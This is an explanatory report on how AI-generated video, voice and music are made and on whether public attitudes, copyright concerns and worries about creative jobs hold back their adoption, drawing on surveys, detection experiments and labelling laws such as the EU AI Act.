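# Public acceptance of AI-generated video: authenticity, copyright and creative work as barriers to adoption

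## How AI video is made, and how public attitudes could hold it back

AI-generated video is video made wholly or mainly by a generative model, a program that learns patterns from existing works and uses them to produce new ones. The model works from text, images or existing footage. In AI-assisted work, people make the work and a model produces or alters part of it, such as a background, an accent or a title sequence. Both have spread since 2023, and both have met objections from viewers who say they do not want to watch generated material, performers and crews who fear for their jobs, and owners of the films and songs that the models learned from.

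Many people may share these objections without slowing the technology down. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* draws on interviews with more than 20 media leaders. Executives gave three reasons why AI had made less headway on set than in planning or post-production: the limits of current tools, the protections that creative workers have in intellectual property, contracts and labour rules, and concerns about what consumers prefer. Only the third reason involves audiences, and it shows what executives worry about, which may not match what viewers do. The limits of the tools have nothing to do with attitudes, so it helps to know how the tools work and where they fail.

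### From a prompt to a clip

Engineers build a video model from training data, an enormous quantity of existing images and footage. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a video model that Alibaba released openly, describes in unusual detail how the company's engineers prepared theirs. They gathered billions of images and videos from "internal copyrighted sources and publicly accessible data". Software then removed blurred, overexposed and indecent material, cropped out watermarks and logos, and rejected images generated by other models, because even a small share of generated images makes the results worse. The first round of filtering removed about half the collection. Descriptions on web pages had too little detail to learn from, so another model wrote a detailed caption for each item. The engineers had trained that captioning model to recognise thousands of celebrities, landmarks and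 film characters.

The video model then learns by removing noise, a method called diffusion. According to *AttentionBender* (2026), a paper on video models as a creative medium, diffusion dominates both commercial and open tools, although users see only a text box. In Wan's version, $x_1$ stands for a clip, $x_0$ for random noise of the same size, and $t$ for a number between 0 and 1. The engineers mix the two, $x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$, and give the model the mixture and the caption. The model estimates $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the clip, and the engineers adjust the model to reduce the squared error of its estimate. After enough examples, it can start from pure noise and a new caption and estimate the direction to a matching clip.

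*How does AI video generation work?* (Retta, 2026), by Leah Retta of the American developer Runway, describes the stages of generating a video. An encoder turns the prompt into numbers that capture its subject, setting, lighting and motion. The model starts from something like television static and removes a little noise at a time over dozens of steps, checking each step against the encoded prompt. A rough shape appears first, followed by detail. A decoder then converts the result into ordinary frames.

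Keeping those frames consistent is the hard part. An 81-frame clip at 1,280 by 720 pixels, a typical size for Wan, holds about 224 million numbers. Wan's encoder compresses them to fewer than 5 million, and the model divides the result into 75,600 patches. Its attention layers relate each patch to all the others in every frame, which is how a jacket keeps its colour as the camera moves round it. Most diffusion models therefore process the whole sequence at once, which gives photorealistic results but is slow, according to MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds*. Researchers at MIT and Adobe have used such a model to train a faster one that predicts one frame after another.

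The typical failures are inconsistencies. Retta lists hands with an extra finger, on-screen text that shifts between frames and reflections that do not match. *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a report by TikTok's owner ByteDance on its own model, also reports lip-sync errors when several people speak. In ByteDance's tests, 98 per cent of clips scored at least three out of five for motion, but only 67 per cent scored four or more. These flaws cost users money. In November 2026, the Chinese technology site DoNews compared four leading models in *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. Its reporter described garbled shop signs and lead characters whose faces changed from shot to shot, and spent 100 yuan (about 14 US dollars) on a handful of test clips.

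Voice models use techniques from both chatbots and video models. The speech model in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), from the French company Mistral, divides a recording into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with 37 tokens, which are numbers from a fixed list. One token represents what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. Given a new text and a voice sample as short as three seconds, one part of the model predicts the speech content token by token, as a chatbot predicts words. Another part starts from noise, as video models do, and produces the sound in eight steps. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) shows that engineers can add the same ability to video models that generate sound. In its tests, likeness to the speaker improved with samples of up to about four seconds and hardly at all beyond that,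 so a voicemail greeting is long enough.

Music generators have two main designs. One turns audio into tokens and predicts them in sequence, and the other, diffusion, removes noise from a compressed version of the sound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) traces both to a group of systems published in 2023. Newer systems often combine them, using a language model to plan the song and a diffusion model to render it. The model in Alibaba's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) plans a melody before it generates a full song with singing, and can also remake an existing song in another style and voice. *HeartMuLa* (2026), a report on a family of open music models, notes that the makers of the commercial song generators Suno and Udio have not published the technical details, so how closely those generators follow these designs is unknown.

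### How much of the work the model makes

People may object to one use of these tools but not another, so it matters how much of a work the model supplies. It supplies the least in planning, where nothing generated reaches the screen. A former streaming executive told McKinsey that people now use AI to bring clearer visual ideas to pitches. Invisible repair goes further and alters recorded material in ways viewers are not meant to notice. For example, producers already use AI to dub programmes into other languages, and viewers who can hear the dubbing may not know that a model did it. The model supplies still more when a work combines generated shots with filmed ones. One case in *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is a scene that Netflix generated for its science-fiction series *The Eternaut*.

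A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real, identifiable person's face, body or voice. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) reports that the online creator Nate Herk gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra one open-ended instruction, to make a YouTube video about the model's own release, and that the finished video was narrated in a cloned voice. A synthetic performer is an invented person who copies no single real individual. Companies such as Synthesia and HeyGen sell AI presenters who read a script to camera, and these are synthetic performers if the face is invented or replicas if it is an employee's.

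Wholly generated works are at the top of the scale. The agency Genre.ai made one, a commercial for the prediction-market company Kalshi, for less than $2,000. People still did a good deal of the work. They generated 300 to 400 clips, kept 15, and cut them together with ordinary editing software.

The scale measures the model's share of the work, which is a poor guide to how much people will mind. They may object more to ten seconds of a cloned voice than to an hour of invented landscape, because cloning a voice can raise a question of consent.

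### The tools, 2023 to December 2026

Runway (2025) calls its Gen-1, released in 2023, the first publicly available video generation model. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024. Kuaishou's Kling and Luma's first model opened for public testing that June, and Google released Veo 2 in December. Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025 with synchronised dialogue and sound effects (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025), and Runway released Gen-4.5 on 1 December. In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in China, which generates picture and sound together in clips of up to 15 seconds. OpenAI then withdrew Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April. On 31 July Seedance 2.5 doubled the maximum length to 30 seconds, and ByteDance presented a short film produced from end to end by the model (ByteDance Seed, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing*, 2026). TMTPost's (钛媒体) *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*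 reported that Kling 4.0 matched that length when testing began on 28 September, by which time makers had begun to compete on price. Kling 4.0 opened to everyone on 15 October. On 5 November Google launched a 15-second model at a 30 per cent lower price (Nangia, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026), and free users can try some of its features in two Google apps (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). In November 2026 Runway still offered Gen-4.5 on all its paid plans, Kling 4.0 and Seedance 2.5 were both in use, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* page still listed Veo and the music model Lyria.

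Sora is the prominent closure among the products in that list, and the reported reasons mostly concern computing resources rather than public disapproval. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, Sora used too much computing power. *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, published by The Information, describes the closure as part of wider cuts to side projects that used a lot of server capacity, at a time when Google and xAI were continuing with video. Only 송 (2026), in *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다*, an article on the South Korean site Wikitree, also cites trouble keeping users. That is evidence of how people behaved, but they could have left out of boredom as easily as on principle. Investors, meanwhile, put 19.8 billion yuan into Kling in a deal that valued it at about $18 billion, DoNews reported.

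### Who accepts what

Acceptance of AI-generated video can mean approving of it, being willing to watch or pay for it, or actually watching or paying for it. Researchers learn about the first two, which are stated attitudes, by asking people. They measure the third, which is observed behaviour, by counting tickets, clicks, streams or sales. Attitudes and behaviour can differ. Someone who thinks a generated advert is shabby may still buy the shoes it advertises, and someone with no objection to generated films may never choose one. Others may enjoy a film without knowing that a model was involved, so their ticket purchases aren't evidence of their views on AI.

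It also matters who accepts AI video, because each group can hold it back in a different way. Audiences can withhold money and attention, usually as individuals. Creative workers (actors, writers, musicians, editors, effects artists) can withhold their labour and bargain together. The studios, advertisers, labels and streaming services that commission work decide whether a project uses AI at all, and their views can change while the public's do not. By July 2026 Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using the technology more openly, according to *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (Agence France-Presse in The Citizen, 2026). This is a change among companies; viewers may have softened too, or the companies may have decided that viewers' objections would cost them little.

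### The argument that attitudes are a barrier

Spelled out, the argument runs from opinion to boardroom in four premises:

1. People object to the use of AI in films, adverts and music.
2. They notice that a particular work used AI, or somebody tells them.
3. They then behave differently: they skip the film, ignore the advert or stop playing the song.
4. Companies hold back as a result.

However strongly people object to AI, their objection reduces a film's audience only if they learn that the film used it and then decide not to watch. As an invented example, suppose that 60 per cent of a film's potential audience object to AI, that half of the objectors learn the film used it, and that one in five of those who learn this stay home. The film then loses 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6 per cent, of its potential audience.

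Each premise also needs to be more specific. Viewers have to object to the particular use of AI, since someone who hates digital replicas may not care about AI storyboards. They can learn that AI was used from a visible flaw, a news story or an AI label, which is a notice that AI made or altered the work. This knowledge then has to change their behaviour, and a viewer who avoids a generated series might have avoided it anyway. Finally, attitudes can hold AI video back in several ways. A studio that fears losing 6 per cent of its audience will weigh that loss against the savings from generated footage. It may drop the idea, or it may move AI from the screen to planning and repair, where fewer people will notice, in which case attitudes have redirected the technology more than slowed it.

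Companies also act on forecasts. An executive who expects a boycott may cancel a generated scene before any viewer has objected, and the consumer worries that McKinsey's interviewees described are forecasts of this kind. In such cases, the third premise affects decisions only as a prediction. This can deter companies for years, but the barrier is vulnerable to the first competitor that uses generated video and loses no customers.

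A second route is through law, contracts and unions, which can restrain a company even if its viewers would accept AI video. A copyright owner can sue, an actor can refuse a clause that permits a replica, and a union can strike for limits on synthetic performers. Toolmakers also set limits. Runway's usage policy, for example, forbids customers to use another person's image or voice without permission, or to generate content in the style of a named living artist. The attitudes that matter on this route are those of people with the power to refuse, so a few thousand organised performers may have more influence than millions of mildly annoyed viewers. The routes can also combine, as when public sympathy helps a union win its terms.

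Each possible barrier to adoption should produce a different pattern of use. If audiences are the barrier, companies should be most cautious where AI is easiest to notice, and undisclosed uses should spread freely. If rules are the barrier, caution should vary with the rules in each country or contract, whether or not viewers can see the difference on screen. If the tools' limitations are the barrier, use should rise with each better model even if public opinion does not change.

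## What people say about AI in surveys

Surveys can test the first premise, that people object to AI in films, adverts and music. Many do, but the share depends on what the AI is used for and how the question is worded. *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports a survey by Gallup and Bentley University in which 49 per cent of US adults took a negative view of businesses using AI to create adverts, 19 per cent took a positive view and 32 per cent were neutral. Such adverts were familiar to most respondents, as 79 per cent said they had seen adverts in the past 30 days that looked AI-made. Yet 75 per cent said it was acceptable for businesses to use AI to help employees brainstorm or draft adverts, provided they clearly disclosed it. At least 24 per cent of the sample (75 + 49 − 100) must therefore take a negative view of businesses using AI to create adverts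 but accept this disclosed use.

### From helping people to replacing them

Gallup found less acceptance of AI in finished adverts than in drafts. With disclosure, 53 per cent accepted AI for the final text, images or video, but 62 per cent rejected AI-made people and voices. Because these figures add up to 115 per cent, at least 15 per cent of respondents accepted generated content in a finished advert but rejected generated people and voices.

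Opinions about AI in films range more widely. For *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), the polling company YouGov asked 1,106 US adults from its opt-in panel, on 2–5 October 2025, whether 15 uses of AI by filmmakers were acceptable or unacceptable. The table shows 11 of these uses; respondents who chose neither answer were not sure.

| Use of AI in making a film | Acceptable (%) | Unacceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|
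| Translating subtitles | 64 | 17 |
| Generating visual effects | 61 | 21 |
| Dubbing into other languages | 52 | 27 |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 45 | 34 |
| De-ageing an actor | 38 | 40 |
| Composing the score | 37 | 44 |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human-written script | 33 | 42 |
| Writing the script | 25 | 57 |
| Making an entire film without human actors or writers | 18 | 63 |
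| Re-creating dead actors | 18 | 59 |
| Replacing all actors with AI-generated characters | 11 | 75 |

Acceptance generally falls as AI moves from helping people to replacing them, but it also depends on whose work is replaced. Most respondents accept AI-translated subtitles and AI-generated effects, even though these can replace translators and effects artists. They object far more when AI replaces the writer or the people on screen. Viewers are much more likely to know an actor's name and face than a subtitler's.

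Wording also accounts for some of the pattern. 42 per cent of respondents called it unacceptable for AI to generate all of a film's visuals and sound, while 75 per cent objected to replacing actors, the use in the last row, even though a fully generated film replaces them just as thoroughly. The most likely explanation is that YouGov mentioned a human scriptwriter in the first case and the replacement of actors in the second. Some respondents may object to a fully generated film only when they are reminded who would lose work.

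The National Research Group (NRG), which studies film audiences, found a similar order of preferences among Gen Z, born between the late 1990s and about 2012. NRG gathered the data for Cheng (2026), *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, which the trade site TheWrap published that November. *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, a summary on the Russian film site Фильм Про, reports that nearly two-thirds of Gen Z respondents thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI. They were more tolerant of AI in colour correction and special effects, and 39 per cent had some interest in films with AI elements, a larger share than among older generations.

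The same respondents were very suspicious of AI in posters and trailers. YouGov also found opposition to AI-made trailers, which 55 per cent of under-30s and 39 per cent of all adults called unacceptable. This hostility doesn't fit the pattern well, because a trailer made with AI need not replace any actor. Perhaps viewers treat a trailer as a sample of the film and suspect that a generated one misrepresents it.

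*AI & Media* (2026), by the American entertainment data company Luminate, reports the same preference for help over replacement in music as well as film. Listeners and viewers are most uncomfortable when AI generates an entire work or replaces a human performance. The polling company Ipsos asked about trust instead, and its *Artificial Intelligence* reports that Americans are most likely to trust humans assisted by AI for creative tasks such as making films or adverts.

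### Disapproval, interest and indifference

YouGov also asked whether an AI-generated character in a live-action film would change people's interest in seeing it. Interest would fall for 53 per cent, stay the same for 26 per cent and rise for 6 per cent, and the rest were unsure. Since 65 per cent had called it unacceptable for an AI character to take a human actor's role, at least 12 per cent disapprove without expecting to lose interest. The 6 per cent figure suggests that studios would attract few people by using an AI character.

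For *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults on 9–15 June 2025. Its sample is stronger than YouGov's because Pew recruits its panel by randomly selecting home addresses. Respondents imagined a painting they really liked, then said whether they would like it more, less or the same after learning that AI had made it. Almost half (49 per cent) would like it less, and 48 per cent would not change their minds. For a song, the figures were 38 and 58 per cent. When asked about a political speech they had liked, 71 per cent said they would think less of a candidate who had used AI to help write it.

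Pew's question is more relevant to a hit song whose AI origin comes out later than to a song that listeners already know is AI-made when they first hear it, because those listeners have no earlier enjoyment to defend.

Pew's respondents may also have pictured a work they only mildly liked. For *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, the writer Deni Ellis Béchard and the Harvard professor Gabriel Kreiman surveyed 150 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person to name their favourite work of art and then imagine that AI had made it with no human involvement. More than 62 per cent said they would like it less, and 32 per cent said their feelings would not change. With so few respondents, the margin of error would be about eight points even in a random sample, so the difference from Pew's 49 per cent is only suggestive.

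Luminate's *How U.S. Audiences Feel About Gen AI in Entertainment Content*, published on 24 July 2026, found that US consumers were "more wary than willing" overall. Luminate measures "net interest", which is the share of people who say AI would make them more interested in a work minus the share who say it would make them less interested. Respondents were most opposed to AI-written news and least opposed to video games with AI-made characters, environments or dialogue. Attitudes to AI in films, television and music were similar, with about a third of respondents neither more nor less interested in each. For games the neutral share was 40 per cent, which is the main reason they met less opposition.

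In an earlier NRG survey, which TheWrap reported in early 2026, indifference was even more common. When asked about various kinds of content, the largest group of respondents usually said AI would make no difference to their interest. Responses were least favorable for albums and podcasts.

Luminate's measure of net interest in music made with AI fell from −13 to −20 between May and November 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Audrey Schomer, who wrote the Luminate report, said that the decline came from people who switched from more interested to less interested. If so, about 3.5 per cent of respondents could have produced all of it, because each switch both shrinks the positive group and enlarges the negative one. Luminate's 2025 year-end report, as described in Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage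 with AI* (2026), put the share less interested in AI-generated music at about 44 per cent.

Ipsos has found less change. For a couple of years, it has asked Americans whether they want humans or AI to create what they read, watch and listen to. *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI* reports a clear preference for humans that has hardly moved as AI content has spread. The two series suggest that opinion has not softened as people have become more familiar with AI content, and Luminate's results suggest it may have hardened.

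### Teenagers, young adults and everyone else

Companies often assume that younger people will be more relaxed about a new technology. Among adults, the surveys mostly point the other way.

| Share giving the answer (%) | 18–29 | 30–44 | Middle group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup: negative view of businesses using AI to create adverts | 66 | 51 | 38 | 46 |
| YouGov: AI visual effects are unacceptable | 32 | 23 | 20 | 11 |
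| YouGov: replacing all actors is unacceptable | 84 | 64 | 73 | 80 |
| YouGov: an AI character would lower interest in a film | 59 | 44 | 56 | 53 |

Gallup's middle group is aged 45 to 59 and YouGov's 45 to 64, so the oldest groups begin at 60 and 65. Adults under 30 are the most negative in every row. Pew similarly found that 66 per cent of under-30s would like a painting less if AI had made it, compared with 36 per cent of people aged 65 and over. For a song, the shares were 53 and 26 per cent. But in YouGov's survey, under-30s were more likely than the oldest group to accept de-ageing an actor (46 per cent against 31 per cent).

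None of those three surveys included anyone under 18, but Luminate's did, and 13- to 17-year-olds had positive net interest in AI-assisted work in every medium. People aged 18 to 24 were far more negative. The two groups' scores were 58 points apart for films and television with AI-written scripts, and also for AI-generated social media content. As a hypothetical example, the gap would be that large if 45 per cent of the teenagers were more interested and 25 per cent less (+20), while 15 per cent of the young adults were more interested and 53 per cent less (−38).

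The split also appears in a survey of more than 1,500 people aged 10 to 24 by the Center for Scholars and Storytellers at the University of California, Los Angeles. *YouTube Is the Top Storytelling Platform for Gen Z and Gen Alpha* (Cobb, 2026) reports that older respondents had more negative opinions of AI. *How are young people redefining modern filmmaking?* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that 44.2 per cent of 10- to 13-year-olds found AI fascinating, while 27.4 per cent of 19-year-olds answered "doom". The answers concern AI in general, and if ages were evenly spread, only about 100 respondents were 19, so the survey supports the direction of Luminate's finding more than its size.

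A single survey can't show whether the teenagers will keep their enthusiasm after they turn 18, but there are signs that young people's opinions can change quickly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 per cent in 2024 to 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. The decline that Luminate recorded in music in 2025 was also especially marked among young listeners, including the generation after Gen Z. A studio that counts on today's 13-year-olds becoming willing buyers of AI films is taking a considerable risk.

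The surveys disagree about older people. Luminate found consumers aged 55 and over the most deeply negative, whereas Pew's oldest respondents were much less bothered than its youngest. This may be because Luminate asked about interest in AI-assisted work, while Pew asked about a work that respondents already liked. Older viewers may not want to seek out AI films but still not mind learning that a favourite song was made by AI.

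### Outside the United States

Opinion elsewhere is also divided, and more favourable in parts of Asia. The software company Meltwater worked with YouGov to survey consumers in several countries for *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Among respondents, 39 per cent were excited about a future with more generative AI and 51 per cent were not, according to the Daily Tribune (2026). AI-generated content was acceptable to 53 per cent in entertainment and 47 per cent in product advertising, but to only 28 per cent from influencers, 21 per cent in news and 18 per cent in political advertising. If they knew that a brand's content was AI-generated, 32 per cent would trust the brand less, according to Daily Guardian's *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*, and 15 per cent would trust it more, according to Meltwater.

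BuzzInContent's *Indians lead the world in embracing AI influencers, YouGov finds* describes YouGov's comparison of feelings about AI in 17 markets. Respondents chose an emotion to describe how they felt about the advance of AI. In India, 30 per cent chose "excited", compared with 7 per cent overall, and 27 per cent chose "optimistic", compared with 16 per cent overall. Indians were also the most open to AI influencers, the invented people who promote products on social media. Because these influencers are synthetic performers, this finding is better evidence about attitudes to AI video than the general questions about AI. It also suggests that the resistance to generated people in Gallup's and YouGov's American surveys is not universal.

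In Britain, YouGov found that 48 per cent of respondents thought it acceptable for filmmakers to use AI and 39 per cent thought it unacceptable, according to Duke University. When YouGov named specific uses in the United States, acceptance ranged from 11 to 64 per cent. The British respondents may have pictured anything from subtitles to a cast of generated actors, so their answers are little guide to what they would think of a particular film.

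### Why the results differ

Surveys disagree partly because of vague wording and partly because of the conditions pollsters attach to their questions. Gallup told respondents that the business had clearly disclosed its use of AI, so they had less reason to worry about being deceived. The 53 per cent it reports for final content is therefore the share who accept AI when its use is disclosed, which does not mean they want it. A company that does not disclose its use of AI cannot count on the same acceptance.

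Offering a middle answer can change a result even more. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026) reports that the American firm Hub Entertainment Research found in late 2025 that 49 per cent of respondents thought generative AI would be good for society, twice the share who thought it would be bad. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 9 per cent said AI does more good than harm, and 39 per cent said the reverse. Part of the difference may be that Hub asked about the future and Gallup about the present, but Gallup also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent did. The two surveys could be used to support opposite claims about whether the public likes AI, when many of the people in both probably have mixed feelings.

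Some survey sponsors have a commercial interest in the results. *Humans still win the content race*, published by EMARKETER, which sells research to marketers, cites the company's own survey from April 2025. In it, 49.5 per cent of Gen Z and 57.3 per cent of millennials said that knowing AI had created an advert or sponsored content made them like it more. This is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that 66 per cent of under-30s view AI advertising negatively. Some of the difference may arise because the surveys were about a year apart and because sponsored content includes posts by influencers whom people already follow. But Gallup's result agrees with Pew's and YouGov's findings on young adults' attitudes, and EMARKETER's does not, so Gallup's deserves more weight.

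Sponsors can also have an interest in showing that people oppose AI. Duke University cites a study by iHeartMedia, a radio and podcast company that employs human presenters, in which 75 per cent of respondents did not want AI in their media. Taken literally, that would rule out the subtitles and visual effects that most of YouGov's respondents accepted. A broad question about "AI" will usually produce a strong headline, even if the sponsor reports the results accurately.

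### The reasons people give

Deception is the best-documented worry. In the Meltwater survey, 73 per cent were concerned that people could use AI-generated content for fake news or scams, 69 per cent that it might contain incorrect or misleading information, and 67 per cent that it would become hard to tell human work from AI work. Hub also found that people worried most about being misled or losing the ability to tell what is real. In its survey, 72 per cent said companies should always disclose any use of AI in what viewers watch, and another 21 per cent wanted disclosure when AI played a major role. But concern about fake news is a poor guide to how people feel about AI in fiction, where everyone knows the events are invented. Respondents in the Meltwater survey seem to have made this distinction, since they accepted AI in entertainment more than twice as often as in news.

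Others doubt the quality of AI work. In the earlier NRG survey, 56 per cent said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and 7 per cent said they already were. This objection should weaken if AI actors improve, unless people think a machine's performance lacks something that technical progress can't supply, and some evidence suggests they do. In Béchard and Kreiman's survey, 81 per cent said that human and AI art differ in emotional value. In the same survey, 42 per cent would call someone who makes art with AI an artist only if that person gave the AI significant guidance, and 31 per cent would not call them an artist at all. In a March 2025 Ipsos survey cited by EMARKETER, 35 per cent of US adults regarded AI-generated art, books, films and similar work as "not real art".

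Most Americans also expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Gallup put the share at 79 per cent, up from 73 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30 it rose from 62 to 75 per cent, and NRG's Gen Z respondents feared for their own employment. Schomer suggests that such fears may help explain why young people have turned against AI music. They can't be the whole explanation, because Gallup's respondents aged 45 to 59 were more likely than the under-30s to expect job losses (84 per cent) but were the age group least hostile to AI adverts. Attitudes to AI content may depend less on expecting job losses in general than on expecting AI to take one's own first job or a favourite actor's next part.

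People also seem more comfortable with personal uses of AI than with commercial ones. In Hub's survey, 40 per cent were completely comfortable with ordinary people using AI for personal reasons, about twice the share who said the same of influencers or companies using it commercially. Among people familiar with AI, 44 per cent said they would definitely or very likely use a tool for making their own videos with Disney characters. Many people who distrust a studio's AI film may therefore be happy to make their own.

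Surveys provide fewer figures on the complaint that AI models steal from artists by learning from or imitating their work without permission. The Center for Digital Thriving's *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* (2026), a study of people aged 14 to 22, lists intellectual property theft among young people's concerns, along with job losses, misinformation and privacy. In Luminate's music research, listeners were particularly negative about new songs in the style or sound of an existing artist. They might object to such songs as theft, but they might equally dislike them as poor imitations, and Luminate did not ask why their views had changed. Schomer thinks musicians' campaigns against AI may have influenced fans. If so, some listeners have taken up the artists' copyright complaint out of loyalty to a favourite singer.

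## Whether people can tell, and what a label changes

Viewers and listeners often don't know that AI was used, because they are poor at recognising generated work and social media platforms leave much of it unlabelled. Labels can reduce clicks on banner adverts and make news seem slightly less accurate, but a test of labels on video adverts found no significant harm.

### Judging clips by eye

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Half were real and half AI-generated, but the researchers did not tell viewers the proportion. Viewers could replay a clip as often as they liked before calling it real or AI-generated.

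On average, viewers in this experiment correctly called 57 per cent of the AI clips AI (the hit rate) and wrongly called 36 per cent of the real clips AI (the false-alarm rate). A high hit rate means little by itself, since a viewer who called every clip AI would score 100 per cent on both. Someone guessing at random would call AI and real clips AI equally often, so the viewers had some ability to tell them apart, but not much. Their success depended heavily on the technique.

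| Type of clip | Share of answers calling it AI (%) |
|---|---|
| Image-to-video: LTX Video animated a still picture | 79 |
| Outpainting: Wan VACE extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame | 49 |
| Text-to-video: Veo 3 generated the whole clip from a description | 43 |
| Real footage | 36 |

Viewers judged Veo 3's clips to be AI-generated only slightly more often than they did real footage. Each technique used a different model, so this may be because Veo 3 was the best of the three models rather than because of the technique. The designers who made the clips also submitted the best of several attempts, as a professional would, so viewers may be better at spotting less carefully made clips. But newer models have come out since the experiment, and detection has probably become harder.

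Viewers also recognised outpainting more often in clips of natural environments (61 per cent of the time) than in clips of historical scenes (32 per cent), but they called 52 per cent of the real nature clips AI. Sarfraz and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards assuming that footage is synthetic. This may be true of nature clips, but across the whole set, exactly half of which was AI, viewers answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

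### What a suspicion is worth

Outside an experiment, AI clips may be much rarer than real ones, and this makes a viewer's suspicions less trustworthy. Suppose that someone watches 1,000 clips, of which 100 are AI, and performs as well as the average viewer in the experiment. They will suspect 57 of the AI clips and 324 of the 900 real ones. Only 57 of the 381 suspected clips, or 15 per cent, are really AI. In general, if $s$ is the share of clips that are AI, $h$ the hit rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that a suspected clip is AI is

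$$\frac{hs}{hs + a(1-s)}.$$

The share of AI material is higher in some places. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found AI-generated content in roughly a quarter of the posts in top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. With $s$ at 25 per cent, a suspected clip has a 35 per cent chance of being AI, so about two suspicions in three would still be wrong.

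People who are not taking a test probably suspect fewer clips, which would lower both the rate of correct detections and the rate of false alarms. Their suspicions would become more accurate only if false alarms fell by a larger proportion than correct detections. At the experiment's rates, if a viewer avoided every clip that looked like AI, most of the clips they skipped would be human work, and they would still unknowingly watch 43 of the 100 AI clips.

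These mistakes harm creators. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed an artist who described a backlash against another artist's animation, in which AI had only adjusted the colour. A second creator, who makes finance posts for Instagram, had used AI to extend pictures to fit a layout but did not disclose it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was generated and scroll past. These are only two interviews, but they show how an accusation can do damage even when it is partly true, because the audience may take "AI" to mean that the whole work was generated when the artist used it only for a minor correction.

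Software also wrongly labels genuine videos as AI-generated, and these errors can be harder to reverse than false accusations from people. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of platforms' policies, found that TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube do not let users remove AI labels applied by the platform, and that only one of the three offers an appeal. When a genuine video embarrasses someone, public suspicion can also help them dismiss it as AI, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

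### Listening to songs

Listeners seem to do even worse with music. Deezer (2025), a French streaming service, commissioned Ipsos to play three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and ask whether each was fully AI-generated. Two of the three were. Deezer reported that 97 per cent failed the test.

The company's announcement does not define failure, but the 97 per cent figure makes most sense if listeners had to classify all three tracks correctly to pass. It would then be the share of listeners who made at least one mistake, not the share of answers that were wrong. Random guessing would give each listener a 12.5 per cent chance of passing. Only 3 per cent passed, which is worse than chance, probably because most listeners took the generated songs for human ones. For example, if listeners had an 80 per cent chance of recognising the human track and a 19 per cent chance of recognising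 each AI track, about 3 per cent would get all three right (0.8 × 0.19 × 0.19).

The test used only three tracks, so the result also depends on which songs Ipsos played. Deezer promotes itself as a service that detects and labels AI music, so it benefits from a finding that people can't detect it themselves. The test is good evidence that a well-chosen AI song can fool most people, but weaker evidence about AI songs in general.

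In the same survey, 80 per cent of respondents wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 52 per cent were uncomfortable that they could not tell the difference. Among people who use streaming services, 40 per cent said they would skip an AI song without listening, while 66 per cent said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. At least 6 per cent therefore gave both answers, which is a reason not to treat either as a forecast. Judging by the listening test, people who want to skip AI songs will need labels to identify them.

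### Who has to label

Several governments now require labels. In the European Union, most of the duties in Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026). Companies that provide generative models must put a machine-readable mark, which viewers can't see, in everything the models produce. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (EY, *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*).

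The duty to tell viewers is narrower and covers deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic generated clip of a real politician or street would normally count, but an obvious cartoon would not. The Act exempts people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes, and it adapts the duty for works that are evidently artistic, fictional or satirical. Much of what appears in films may therefore need a less prominent notice or none. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that companies do not have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August. Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 50, according to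 the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

New York's law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, according to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*. An advertiser must disclose an AI-generated spokeswoman, but the law is not aimed at adverts that only place a real actress on an AI-generated beach. Gallup's respondents made a similar distinction when they accepted AI in finished adverts but rejected AI-made people.

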